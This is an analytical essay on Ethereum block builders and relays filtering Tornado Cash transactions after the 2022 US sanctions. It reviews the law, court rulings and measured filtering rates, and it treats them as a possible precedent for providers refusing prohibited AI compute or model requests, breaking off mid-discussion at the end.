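# Sanctions filtering by Ethereum block builders and relays as a precedent for blocking prohibited AI compute and model requests

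## How Ethereum blocks are made and what the 2022 sanctions banned

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that independent computers around the world keep in sync without a bank or company in charge. People use it to send its currency, ether (ETH), and to run smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that hold and pay out money by fixed rules. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of these programs, and some of the firms that assemble and pass on Ethereum's blocks began leaving out transactions that involved it. This is filtering, in which an intermediary deliberately refuses to carry something because a rule or policy prohibits it. Many writers on Ethereum call it censorship. It is a possible precedent for AI, where a ban on some kinds of training or use would also depend on intermediaries refusing service.

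### Why proposers buy their blocks

Ethereum's ledger grows one block at a time, and each block is a batch of transactions in a fixed order. Until 15 September 2022, Ethereum ran on proof of work, in which miners competed to add blocks by using computing power. It then switched to proof of stake, a change its users call the merge. Blocks are now added by validators, computers whose owners have each locked up at least 32 ETH as a deposit against bad behaviour. Time is divided into 12-second slots, 7,200 of them a day. For each slot, the network picks one validator at random as the proposer, who may add one block, and a committee of other validators checks it. The merge came 38 days after the Treasury acted, so the intermediaries had to decide how to respond to the sanctions while the block market was just starting up.

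A proposer can fill its block on its own by choosing the waiting transactions that pay best. Each transaction pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and a priority fee, which is a tip to whoever made the block.

The order of the transactions is also worth money. For example, a large purchase of a token on an exchange that runs as a smart contract will push up the token's price. A trader who sees the purchase waiting can profit by buying just before it and selling just after, at the original buyer's expense (a "sandwich attack"). Other traders profit from price gaps between exchanges, or from closing out loans whose collateral has lost value. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is everything that someone can gain by including, excluding or reordering transactions.

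Most validators lack the skill, fast software and access to private orders needed to find these profits, but the money matters to them. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) puts the network's fixed reward for proposing a block at about 0.034 ETH. Average income from tips and direct payments, which depends on what is in the block, was 0.1126 ETH per block, more than three times as much.

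This led to a market in which specialists called builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have a proposer use them. The last transaction in each of these blocks pays the proposer the amount bid, and the builder keeps whatever is left. According to ethereum.org's explainer *Proposer-builder separation*, the aim was to let someone running a single validator at home earn much the same from MEV as a large institution. Services called relays connect builders and proposers.

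A validator that wants blocks from outside builders installs MEV-Boost, a program maintained by the company Flashbots, and lists the relays it will accept blocks from. Validators can instead skip the program and build their own blocks (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023, *Blockchain Censorship*), but few do. By May 2023, according to Neuder and Drake (2023) in *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?*, about 90% of Ethereum's blocks came through MEV-Boost.

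### One payment, from wallet to block

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, uses the example of Alice, who pays for a dinner and asks her friends, including Charlie, to repay her in ETH. Charlie's repayment passes through several parties, which differ considerably in what they can see and refuse.

Charlie's wallet software writes the transaction (his address, Alice's address, the amount and the tip) and signs it with his private key. Most wallets then send it to a company that runs an entry point to the network. That company can read the whole transaction and refuse to pass it on. For example, Infura, a large provider of such entry points, blocked sanctioned parties in March 2022 (Wahrstätter et al.). Charlie can get around a refusal by switching to another provider or running his own node.

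**The public pool.** Once one computer on the network accepts the transaction, it sends a copy to its neighbours, which forward it to theirs. The payment is now in the mempool, the pool of pending transactions, where anyone can read it. Each computer keeps its own copy of the pool, so there is no central pool to delete the payment from. Charlie can also skip the pool and send his transaction privately to a builder or validator. Only the recipients then see it until it appears on the blockchain. Traders send transactions privately to keep rivals from copying them or trading against them.

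Builders read the pool and add transactions they have received privately, including bundles from professional traders known as searchers. A builder sees every transaction in full and has complete discretion over which ones to include. If it skips Charlie's payment, nobody is notified. The payment stays in the pool, and another builder can include it in the next slot, 12 seconds later. This kind of filtering delays a transaction, but blocking it entirely would require a refusal by everyone who might otherwise carry it. How close a few firms could come to that depends on how concentrated block building is, and it is quite concentrated. Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 builders accounted for about 79% of the blocks in their sample.

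The builder sends the finished block to one or more relays, which check that it is valid and hold it in escrow. Like the builder, a relay can see every transaction. It cannot remove Charlie's payment from someone else's block, so it can filter only by rejecting the entire block. Builders who want a filtering relay to accept their blocks therefore have a reason to leave such transactions out. Relays advertise their policies. In September 2022, Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* described how the company bloXroute ran a "Regulated" relay, which excluded transactions from sanctioned addresses, and a "Max Profit" relay, which simply took the most valuable block.

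Each relay sends the proposer the price offered for its best block and the block's header, a short summary that fixes the contents without showing them. The proposer picks the highest bid and signs that block's header, and the relay releases the full block only after that. The contents are hidden until then because a proposer who could read them before signing might copy the profitable trades and leave the builder unpaid. Once it has signed, it would lose part of its deposit if it signed a different block for the same slot.

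A proposer using MEV-Boost therefore cannot object to Charlie's payment, because it does not know the payment is there. It can still filter indirectly by connecting only to relays that filter. Brownworth and colleagues also point out that proposers learn which builder made each block, and since builders tend to stick to one policy, the builder's name is a fair guide to the block's contents. They found some proposers that never proposed a block containing a Tornado Cash transaction. A proposer that builds its own block sees every transaction and can leave out any it chooses.

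**The rest of the network.** The proposer broadcasts the block, the committee votes on it, and the other nodes update their copies of the ledger. By now everyone can read Charlie's payment, and any of these computers could in principle reject a block because of its contents. Brownworth and colleagues counted about 7,500 nodes and saw no apparent effort to do so, though they did not study this closely. Nodes mostly accept any block that follows the technical rules.

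The designers hoped that separating proposers from builders would make censorship harder. In the version that ethereum.org describes, the proposer could limit the builder's control by supplying an inclusion list, a list of pending transactions that the next block must contain. MEV-Boost separated the two roles but had no such list. In practice, this moved discretion over individual transactions from many scattered validators to a small number of builders and relays, many of them ordinary companies with offices and lawyers. Each bought block carries its builder's address, and relays publish which blocks they delivered, so researchers have been able to work out who filtered.

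Ethereum's developers plan to build the sale of blocks into the network's rules in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. This would remove the need for relays and MEV-Boost, although builders and proposers could still use them for features the rules don't cover, according to ethereum.org's *Glamsterdam* page. The upgrade went live on one test network, Sepolia, on 6 October 2026. The Ethereum Foundation then postponed a trial on a second, Hoodi, in its *Protocol Announcements* (2026). Developers have since set that trial for 15 December but have not yet set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). For now, blocks still follow the route that Charlie's payment took.

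### How Tornado Cash works

Anyone who knows that an address belongs to Alice can look up every payment she has sent or received with it. This hardly matters for a dinner bill, but it does if Alice is collecting money for a surprise party and the guest of honour knows both her address and Charlie's. Charlie then needs a way to pay Alice without creating a public record that links their addresses.

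Tornado Cash, launched in August 2019, is a mixer that pools money from many people so that outsiders cannot tell whose is whose. It has separate pools for fixed amounts, such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ETH. Suppose Charlie and four strangers each put 1 ETH into the 1 ETH pool. The ledger shows the five deposits and the addresses they came from. Each depositor keeps a secret code. Days later, one of them uses a new address to request 1 ETH and submits a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that the person holds the code for one of the deposits without revealing which. The contract checks the proof and sends the money. An observer has a one in five chance of guessing which depositor withdrew it, or one in 1,000 if there are 1,000 depositors.

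Much of Charlie's anonymity comes from deposits and withdrawals all being the same size. If he could deposit and withdraw 3.7 ETH, the unusual amount would link the two transactions however many other people were using the pool. He can also lose his anonymity by withdrawing to his old address or by taking the money out a minute after putting it in.

A new address has no ETH to pay the fee for its first transaction, and sending it some would create the link Charlie is trying to avoid. Third parties called relayers (unrelated to the relays that pass blocks to proposers) can pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Circuit Judge Willett (2024) gives a simplified example in which a user withdraws 100 ETH and receives 97 after a network fee of 1 ETH and a relayer's fee of 2 ETH. Relayers never hold the money, and using one is optional.

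People had ordinary reasons to use Tornado Cash. The plaintiffs who sued to overturn the sanctions in *Van Loon* included Tyler Almeida, who donated to the Ukrainian war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift, and Kevin Vitale, who turned to Tornado Cash after someone connected his crypto activity to his home address. Thieves also used it, because stolen coins are easy to follow on a public ledger and a thief has to break the trail before cashing out. In March 2022 attackers took $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains. They sent hundreds of millions of it through Tornado Cash (Wu and Bear, 2026, *Crypto privacy after sanctions*). US officials attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which hacks for the North Korean state.

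It is unclear how much of Tornado Cash's use was lawful and how much was criminal. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, but the thefts it itemised come to about $559 million: $455 million from the Lazarus Group, $96 million from a June 2022 theft and $7.8 million from one that August. Wu and Bear cite a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that roughly 70% of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit. The $7 billion and 70% figures can both be right only if more than $23 billion passed through the mixer. The Treasury's figure probably includes a good deal of lawful money, but even on the St. Louis estimate close to a third of the volume was illicit, which is a lot for any financial service.

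The authorities could have ordered a company to screen its customers or close, but Tornado Cash's developers had made that impossible. They could at first update the pool contracts, but gave up that power in 2020 through a procedure with more than 1,100 participants that made at least twenty contracts permanently unchangeable. Since then no one has been able to alter, pause or remove the pools without changing Ethereum itself. Holders of a token called TORN can vote on some optional features, but their votes do not affect the pools. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) notes that one of the founders told an interviewer in January 2022 that the design was meant to be "unstoppable". The main websites through which most people reached the pools went offline after the sanctions, but anyone able to get a transaction into an Ethereum block can still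 use the contracts directly.

That last condition is why builders and relays became involved. When there is no operator to pressure, only users and the people who carry their transactions can stop a deposit.

### What the Treasury did on 8 August 2022

On 8 August 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that runs US sanctions, added Tornado Cash to its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List). It acted under Executive Order 13694, which covers those who give material support to serious cyber-enabled crime from abroad. The entry listed the website and, by the count in Willett's opinion, 37 smart contracts, including at least twenty that cannot be changed.

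OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* page defines the SDN List as a list of people, groups and companies whose assets are blocked and with whom US persons may generally not deal. US persons are US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone physically in the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. They must freeze any property of a listed party that they hold and report it to OFAC. They may not supply the party with funds, goods or services, or accept any from it, unless OFAC grants a licence or an exemption applies. The prohibition also covers transactions that only pass through the United States. The sanctions left most people outside the country free to use Tornado Cash, so even full compliance would not have ended its use.

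OFAC has included blockchain addresses in its sanctions list since 2018, so crude filtering is easy: a builder can compare each transaction's addresses with the list and drop the matches. Researchers use the same test, counting a transaction as sanctioned if it involves an address that is on the list at the time. The law covers more than this test does. Wahrstätter and colleagues note that OFAC itself says the listed addresses are not exhaustive, so a builder who screens out all of them may still include payments for a sanctioned person who has opened a new address.

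Before OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, the addresses it listed had belonged to people or organizations. Blender.io, the first mixer it sanctioned, in May 2022, was a service whose operators took custody of customers' bitcoin, and the sanctions shut it down. Tornado Cash was what the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), called a "non-entity software protocol", the first such designation. The Treasury's announcement said that sanctions aim to change behaviour and that those who change theirs can be removed from the list. That aim could apply to the people around Tornado Cash, one of whose developers Dutch police arrested within days, but not to the pool contracts, whose behaviour was fixed.

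The announcement also did not make clear who else had to act. In it, the Treasury told "virtual currency firms" to treat mixers as high-risk but did not mention builders, relays or validators. Each had to judge whether putting a stranger's transaction into a block, or passing on a block that contained one, counted as a service to a sanctioned party. They made that judgement for two and a half years, although the designation's legal standing was doubtful. A federal appeals court held in November 2024 that the unchangeable contracts were not "property" that OFAC could block, and the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

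### The counterparts in AI

Builders and relays were gatekeepers, intermediaries that can stop or hinder someone else's prohibited act by refusing to take part. In AI, chip sellers, cloud providers and model providers could play this role. Chip sellers supply the specialised processors for training and running AI models. Cloud providers own these processors in bulk and rent out time on them. Model providers run a model on computers they control, so every user's request to it passes through them. No model provider controls access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the model's parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer's involvement, much as anyone who can get a transaction into an Ethereum block can use Tornado Cash. If a government prohibited certain AI workloads or requests, could cloud and model providers enforce the prohibition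 by refusing them, and how much would their refusal achieve while other suppliers still accepted them?

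## What the law required of builders and relays

US sanctions law had no rules specific to block builders, relays or validators, and no court decided whether it covered them. A lawyer advising one of these firms in August 2022 had to work from general rules written with exchanges, payment companies and banks in mind. Those rules were alarmingly broad, but there was a decent argument that they didn't apply.

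### What OFAC told the industry

The closest thing to instructions was OFAC's October 2021 guidance for the virtual currency industry. OFAC addressed it to technology companies, exchangers, administrators, wallet providers, users and miners. Ethereum still ran on mining at the time, and miners chose transactions and put them into blocks, a job that builders and proposers now share. So OFAC evidently thought that people who make blocks had some sanctions responsibilities, but it didn't explain what they were.

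Its case studies are about firms with customers. A US company that looked after clients' digital assets settled with OFAC in 2020. It had recorded users' IP addresses for security but had not used them to block users in Iran, Cuba and other sanctioned places. A payment processor settled in 2021 because it had screened the merchants it served but not the people buying from them, even though it held some of the buyers' names and addresses. Both firms had ignored information they already had, which is a worrying precedent for builders because they can read every transaction in full, although they have no account holders to question.

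OFAC also warned that liability is generally strict, so it can often fine a US person who neither knew nor had reason to know that a transaction broke the rules. OFAC only "strongly encourages" compliance programmes and requires no particular software, though it may treat a good programme as a reason for leniency. Screening was therefore optional, but a firm that skipped it was still liable for any prohibited transaction it carried out.

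OFAC does not claim that its list of addresses is complete. According to its *Questions on Virtual Currency*, anyone who holds property at an unlisted address that they believe belongs to a sanctioned person should freeze the property and report it. The 2021 guidance suggests looking for unlisted addresses that share a wallet with a listed one or have traded with one in the past. A builder that dropped every transaction matching the list therefore couldn't be sure it had done enough.

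The designation of 8 August 2022 gave intermediaries little guidance. The U.S. Treasury told virtual currency firms to process transactions only if they had controls to stop criminals from using mixers to launder money. People outside the block market were also confused about what the sanctions covered. Fortune (2022) quoted the view that anyone who interacted with the listed addresses would presumably be in "technical violation", even if they had only been sent a few dollars from the mixer without their consent.

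OFAC answered some of these questions on 13 September, about five weeks after the sanctions and two days before the merge. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), US persons needed a licence for any transaction involving Tornado Cash or its listed addresses. The rules technically covered people who had received small unsolicited payments ("dusting"), but OFAC would not prioritise pursuing them for late reports. OFAC also allowed people to copy, publish and teach the mixer's code, and it promised a favourable response to users who applied to recover stranded money, according to The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. It gave no guidance specifically for builders or validators.

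On 8 November 2022 OFAC withdrew its designation of Tornado Cash and issued a new one, which kept the original cybercrime order as a basis and added Executive Order 13722, which covers support for the North Korean government. Willett counted 53 Ethereum addresses in the new entry. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2023), OFAC had traced 2,001 ETH from the main address the Lazarus Group used for its largest theft to another address, which then put 2,000 ETH into Tornado Cash in batches of 100.

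OFAC described Tornado Cash as an entity, a category that includes partnerships, associations and other organisations. In the government's account, the entity consisted of the developers who launched the mixer and a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), through which holders of the TORN token vote. Builders did no business with the developers or the DAO and only carried transactions to and from the contracts, so what the law required of them depended largely on whether the contracts were the entity's property.

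### Can a program that nobody controls be property?

The main statute behind the sanctions is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. The ban on the pools was valid only if Tornado Cash was a foreign national or person, the pools were property, and Tornado Cash had an interest in them. Six users sued in September 2022 and eventually disputed all three conditions.

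The users lost in the Texas district court on 17 August 2023. The court deferred heavily to OFAC, asking whether its decisions were "plainly inconsistent" with its own regulations. It found that the founders, developers and DAO were an association in the ordinary sense, because they had combined for a common purpose. They had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set up a scheme for compensating relayers. The users objected that TORN holders might never intend to vote, and the court replied that the same is true of shareholders.

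OFAC's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". The court treated a smart contract as a unilateral contract, an offer that anyone can accept by doing what it requires. The users had compared smart contracts to a vending machine to show that the contracts ran without human help, but the court thought the comparison helped the government, since a vending machine also makes a standing offer to anyone. As evidence that Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools, the court cited the TORN that the DAO earned from transactions using relayers, which made up almost 84% of the total.

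The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision on 26 November 2024. By then the Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright* (2024), which requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Judge Willett, writing for the panel, started from the ordinary meaning of property, which is something a person can own. Ownership requires some control, including the right to exclude others. Nobody has been able to exclude anyone from the pools since 2020. He noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money even with the sanctions in force.

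Willett then argued that OFAC's own definition led to the same result, because everything on its list of examples, from bank deposits to patents, can be owned. The pools are not contracts, because a contract needs two parties and a pool has nobody on the other side. They also differ from a vending machine, whose owner can restock or unplug it, because Tornado Cash's developers could not change the pools or shut them down. Nor are the pools services, because a service involves human effort and the code is only a tool. On the point about money, he noted that the fees came through a separate relayer registry, which people could still change, and not from the pools.

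The Fifth Circuit's reasoning on ownership is more convincing than the district court's. The district court showed that a group of people had built the pools and profited from the business around them, but not that anyone still controlled the pools. But the Fifth Circuit's ruling covered only the unchangeable contracts, and Judge Willett took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in them. He accepted that someone could own a contract that can still be changed, so the decision did not clear all 53 addresses.

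The opinion also did not address block building. Willett wrote that smart contracts "do not require validators" and that the pools remained accessible to anyone with an internet connection. In practice, every deposit and withdrawal must be included in a block, so the court did not consider the people best placed to stop one.

Tornado Cash's addresses stayed on the sanctions list for almost four more months. The Fifth Circuit's precedents bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a cautious firm in New York had some reason to keep filtering. The U.S. Treasury told the district court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025. The following month the court entered judgment for the users, holding the designation unlawful and barring the Treasury from enforcing it. None of this affected the addresses of sanctioned people and groups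 such as Lazarus.

### Did builders have to filter?

The case for a duty to filter rests on the breadth of the ban. A US person may not provide services to a sanctioned party or for its benefit, and may not accept funds from it. A builder provides a service to whoever sends a transaction, and it collects a tip. If a US builder includes a transaction from a listed address belonging to the Lazarus Group, it takes a sanctioned group's money in return for moving the group's ether. A payment company would break the law by doing much the same thing, and it is hard to see why a builder would be treated differently. The Fifth Circuit's ruling doesn't help the builder here, because ether in the group's wallet is clearly property.

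Transactions with the pools are a harder case. The tip usually comes from an ordinary user or a relayer, who may not be under sanctions. In that case, the builder is liable only if including the transaction in a block counts as dealing in Tornado Cash's property or providing a service for its benefit. OFAC could argue this while the designation stood, but most of the argument fails if the pools were never property.

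OFAC's procedures also fit block building badly. A firm that holds sanctioned property must deny everyone access to it and report it within ten business days. Builders and relays never hold the money in the transactions they carry, so they have nothing to freeze. OFAC also requires a report whenever a firm rejects a transaction because of sanctions. If a builder passes over the same pending payment in five consecutive slots, it is unclear whether the builder would have to file one report, five or none.

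A duty on proposers would be even stranger. A proposer using MEV-Boost commits to a block before seeing what is in it. Under strict liability, not knowing the contents would be no defence, so a US proposer could avoid liability only by building its own blocks or taking them from relays that filter. And if passing on a transaction is a violation, thousands of ordinary nodes that copy and forward pending transactions are also breaking the law, which OFAC probably never intended.

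Still, the law can treat a party that selects transactions differently from one that forwards whatever arrives. The duty looks most plausible for a US builder handling a transaction from a sanctioned person's own address. It looks less plausible for a relay, which can only accept or reject a whole block, and least plausible for a proposer that accepts blocks without seeing their contents.

Firms outside the United States had more freedom but still faced some legal risk. Under most sanctions programmes, OFAC prohibits non-US persons from causing a US person to commit a violation. It can also sanction anyone who gives a sanctioned party financial, material or technological support. A foreign builder might have worried more about being sanctioned itself than about being fined.

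OFAC is not publicly known to have penalised any builder, relay or validator for carrying a Tornado Cash transaction. It could easily have found candidates, since the blocks are public and most carry the builder's address. This suggests that OFAC either doubted its legal position or had higher priorities. It is only moderate evidence, because OFAC can also close a matter with a cautionary or "no action" letter, which may never become public.

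### What the firms said and did

A firm could filter because it believed the law required it, because it feared a penalty, or because it didn't want to help money launderers. The blocks would be the same in each case, so identifying the reason requires looking at the firm's statements and other choices.

BloXroute ran one relay that filtered transactions for sanctions and another that did not. It probably would not have run both if it had been convinced that US law forbade relays to carry these transactions, or if it had objected to them on principle. It seems more likely that the company was serving customers with different tolerances for legal risk.

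Flashbots' relay excluded transactions involving sanctioned addresses. But in August 2022 Flashbots published the relay's code, which made it easier for others to run relays with different policies. This is consistent with a company that wanted to limit its own exposure but did not mind if others carried the transactions.

Some operators refused to filter on principle. The team behind the ultra sound relay advertised it as "credibly neutral", meaning it would not favour some users' transactions over others. An operator's principles are hard to separate from its view of the legal risk, because neutrality is easier for an operator who thinks that risk is small.

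The public evidence suggests that firms were managing risk more than acting on a settled view of the law. But that evidence covers only a few firms, and companies have good reasons not to publish their lawyers' advice.

### Prosecuting the developers

Governments also prosecuted Tornado Cash's developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed.

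US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Tornado Cash founders Roman Storm and Roman Semenov on 23 August 2023, six days after the Treasury won in court in Texas. Mondaq lists three conspiracy charges: to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The charges were based on the founders' alleged creation, operation and promotion of the mixer.

The Fifth Circuit's decision limited OFAC's power to sanction the code but left the Justice Department's ability to prosecute people largely unchanged, as the law firm Reed Smith pointed out. In such cases, prosecutors have to show that particular people agreed to commit a crime, not that anybody owns the pools.

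In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the unlicensed money transmitting charge but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. He then asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

The jury's failure to agree on the sanctions charge may somewhat reassure builders, since Storm was far more closely involved with Tornado Cash than they were. His conviction is less reassuring, because his defence was that he never controlled users' money, and a builder accused of transmitting money would make the same argument. The comparison is limited, though, because prosecutors accused Storm of running and promoting a particular service, while a builder handles transactions of every kind.

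Prosecution may well deter future developers, but it could not shut down the pools, so anyone who wanted to stop a new deposit still needed the people making blocks to cooperate.

### What a vague duty achieved

One lesson is that a vague duty leads firms to filter too much or too little. Some firms left out every transaction that involved a listed address, including payments by people outside the United States who were mostly free to use Tornado Cash. On the Fifth Circuit's reading, the pools should never have been off limits. Other firms carried everything, including transactions from sanctioned hackers that a US builder very likely should have refused. Because the list was incomplete, even a firm that screened against it and believed it was being careful could refuse lawful payments and carry unlawful ones.

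Vague rules worked rather well for the government. Several important intermediaries began filtering although OFAC had never named them, explained their duties or fined any of them. A rough calculation shows why. In 2022 OFAC could impose a civil penalty of up to about $331,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. Suppose a builder stood to earn $10 from a Tornado Cash transaction, which is less than an hour of a sanctions lawyer's time would have cost. If the builder feared a $331,000 penalty, filtering made financial sense as long as it thought the chance of being fined was above about 1 in 33,000. With a penalty a tenth as large, the threshold was still only about 1 in 3,300.

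This reply is largely right about the firms that US authorities could easily reach, but their caution depended heavily on filtering being cheap. OFAC's list gave builders a simple test, and they lost very little by turning the transactions away. A cloud provider that refused an AI developer could lose a contract worth millions of dollars, and it would have no list of prohibited workloads to check against. Fear of an undefined penalty would have to be much stronger to produce the same caution. It would also do little to sway a provider that thought it was beyond the government's reach, just as it failed to sway the relays that did not filter.

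## Which builders and relays filtered, measured from the blocks

A block that contains a Tornado Cash deposit shows that its builder did not filter that deposit, but a block without one is almost no evidence of filtering, because most blocks would lack one anyway. Wahrstätter and colleagues found Tornado Cash transactions in about 8.5% of blocks before the sanctions. In October 2022, people made only 1,630 deposits and withdrawals in a month with room for about 223,000 blocks, so fewer than 1% of blocks can have held one. A builder with no filter could easily make a hundred blocks in a row without including a sanctioned transaction.

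### Telling a filter from bad luck

To get around this problem, researchers can compare a firm's record with those of other firms over the same period. Wahrstätter and colleagues collected the deposits and withdrawals at 22 Tornado Cash pools from January 2021 to 15 November 2022, including the two months after the merge. In those two months, Bitcoin Suisse, a Swiss crypto company, proposed 9,274 blocks, and none contained a Tornado Cash transaction. Lido, the largest group of validators, proposed 119,068 blocks, and 507 of them (0.43%) contained at least one.

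At Lido's rate, Bitcoin Suisse would have proposed about 40 blocks containing a Tornado Cash transaction. If each block had an independent 0.43% chance of containing one, the chance of finding none in 9,274 blocks would be 0.9957 to the power of 9,274, or less than one in a hundred thousand trillion. That exact figure is unreliable because Tornado Cash transactions come in bursts and Lido is an imperfect benchmark, but these problems are very unlikely to account for the difference between 40 blocks and zero. Lido's rate was also probably lower than it would have been without filtering, because many of its blocks must have come through relays that filtered.

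Bitcoin Suisse got only 0.28% of its blocks from outside builders, so it chose the transactions in nearly all of its blocks itself. It almost certainly filtered those transactions, even though US sanctions probably didn't apply directly to a Swiss company.

Figment, a staking company, also had no Tornado Cash transactions in its 8,400 blocks. But 96.8% of those blocks came from outside builders through relays that filtered. At Lido's rate, the remaining 270 or so blocks would contain roughly one Tornado Cash transaction on average, with about a one in three chance of containing none. Figment did filter in the sense that it chose those relays, but its record is very weak evidence of whether it filtered when it could choose transactions freely.

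Looking only for proposers with no Tornado Cash transactions in their blocks can also miss possible filtering. Wahrstätter and colleagues singled out Bitcoin Suisse and Figment, but in the same data only five of the 29,317 blocks that the exchange Binance proposed contained Tornado Cash transactions, compared with about 125 expected at Lido's rate. Binance may have filtered its own blocks or bought them through filtering relays, and we can't tell which from the totals. A small proposer may have no such transactions just by chance. At Lido's rate, it would need about 700 blocks without one before the probability of such a run fell below 5%.

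The same test works for builders. Flashbots' builders made 98,521 blocks without any Tornado Cash transactions, and builder0x69 included one in only 27 of its 50,650 blocks. Both were clearly filtering, or at least building for relays that did. Wahrstätter and colleagues say that all four of the largest builders filtered, but their count doesn't support this for beaverbuild, which included Tornado Cash transactions in 352 of its 15,412 blocks (2.3%), more than five times Lido's rate.

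### Ethermine, before the merge

Some filtering began before the merge, in the five weeks after the sanctions. Ethermine, a mining pool with about 22% of Ethereum's mining power, made 203 blocks a day containing Tornado Cash transactions before the sanctions and about 21 a day after them.

Part of this fall happened because fewer people were using Tornado Cash. The other large miners' counts fell by 50% to 65%, although none had obviously changed its policy. If Ethermine's count had fallen by the same proportion, it would still have made 71 to 102 such blocks a day. So filtering probably accounts for 50 to 80 missing blocks a day, well short of the 200 that Wahrstätter and colleagues, in their introduction, attribute to Ethermine's refusal.

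No large miner completely stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Ethermine still mined 21 blocks a day that contained them, possibly because its filter missed some or because it took some time to switch the filter on.

### Where the 46% figure comes from

Wahrstätter and colleagues found that firms filtering for sanctions made at least 46% of Ethereum's blocks in the two months after the merge. The figure comes from Flashbots' relay alone, which delivered 203,971 of the 443,831 blocks in their data. None of the relay's blocks contained a deposit to or withdrawal from the pools.

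Many people quoted a figure of about 80% for the same autumn, which is consistent with Flashbots' relay delivering 46% of all blocks. Only 58% of blocks in the data came from outside builders, and the relay delivered about 80% of those.

The 46% figure leaves out three smaller relays that also advertised filtering (Eden, Blocknative and bloXroute's Regulated relay). Adding their blocks brings the total to about half. But the 46% counts every block that passed through a filtering relay, and most of those had nothing to filter, so it doesn't mean that filtering removed a transaction from that share of blocks.

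### Relays that broke their promises

A relay's advertised policy is only a rough guide to the blocks it delivered. Heimbach and colleagues checked blocks from eleven relays between 15 September 2022 and 31 March 2023 for transfers of ether and several major tokens to or from any sanctioned Ethereum address. They found such transfers in blocks from every relay. This test is much broader than counting deposits and withdrawals at the Tornado Cash pools.

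| Relay | Advertised a sanctions filter? | Blocks with a sanctioned transaction | Share of its blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | No | 1,012 | 14.4% |
| Relayooor | No | 162 | 5.7% |
| bloXroute Ethical | No | 780 | 5.4% |
| bloXroute Max Profit | No | 10,038 | 5.4% |
| Ultra Sound | No | 3,289 | 3.3% |
| GnosisDAO | No | 2,225 | 3.0% |
| Blocknative | Yes | 1,001 | 1.8% |
| Aestus | No | 35 | 1.1% |
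| bloXroute Regulated | Yes | 254 | 0.8% |
| Eden | Yes | 81 | 0.3% |
| Flashbots | Yes | 1,451 | 0.2% |

Blocknative did worst among the relays that promised to filter. Its rate of 1.8% was slightly above the average for all relayed blocks (1.7%) and well above the rate at Aestus, which made no such promise. Flashbots let through more sanctioned transactions in total, but it delivered about twelve times as many blocks as Blocknative.

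The filters still made a large difference. Based on the table's figures, the four filtering relays delivered about two thirds of relayed blocks but only 14% of those containing a sanctioned transaction. If sanctioned transactions had been spread evenly across relayed blocks, the four would have delivered about five times as many such blocks. Many of the transactions they refused will have ended up in other relays' blocks, so this doesn't mean that the filters stopped four fifths of sanctioned transactions.

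Blocks that proposers built themselves, without MEV-Boost, were about twice as likely to contain a sanctioned transaction as blocks they bought through it. The designers who separated block building from block proposing had hoped for the opposite.

Many of the leaks came from out-of-date lists. OFAC added Ethereum addresses on 8 November 2022, and Flashbots updated its relay's list two days later. OFAC made another update on 1 February 2023, but Flashbots' list still didn't include it on 1 May.

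Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the November update in *SoK*. Before it, Flashbots was the only one of the four relays promising to filter that had delivered no blocks with sanctioned transactions. After it, all four missed the new addresses. A transaction involving one of these, the TORN token contract, went through Flashbots' relay on 29 November, nearly three weeks after Flashbots had supposedly updated its list. Its list update was therefore probably incomplete.

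A bank that misses a sanctioned name can sometimes reverse or freeze the payment later, but a relay cannot remove a transaction from the blockchain.

Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, extended the block data to October 2023. They found sanctioned transactions in an average of 2.95% of a relay's blocks, 1.08% of a builder's and 1.58% of a validator's. The three groups were largely handling the same blocks, so these figures don't show that builders filtered almost three times as strictly as relays. The gaps probably arise because the averages give a tiny firm as much weight as a huge one, and less active firms tended to have higher rates. The table above has the same problem. Its eleven percentages average 3.8%, but only 1.7% of the blocks contained a sanctioned transaction.

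Boss and Bodó also trained a model to predict which blocks contained sanctioned transactions. The relay, the builder and the block's timing were among the most useful predictors, while the MEV in the block helped little. This suggests that the firms' policies mattered more than the money at stake in a particular block. The model was 99% accurate, about the same as if it had always guessed "no", because few blocks contained sanctioned transactions. It found only 29% of those blocks, although its positive guesses were usually right.

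I'm less convinced by another of their findings.

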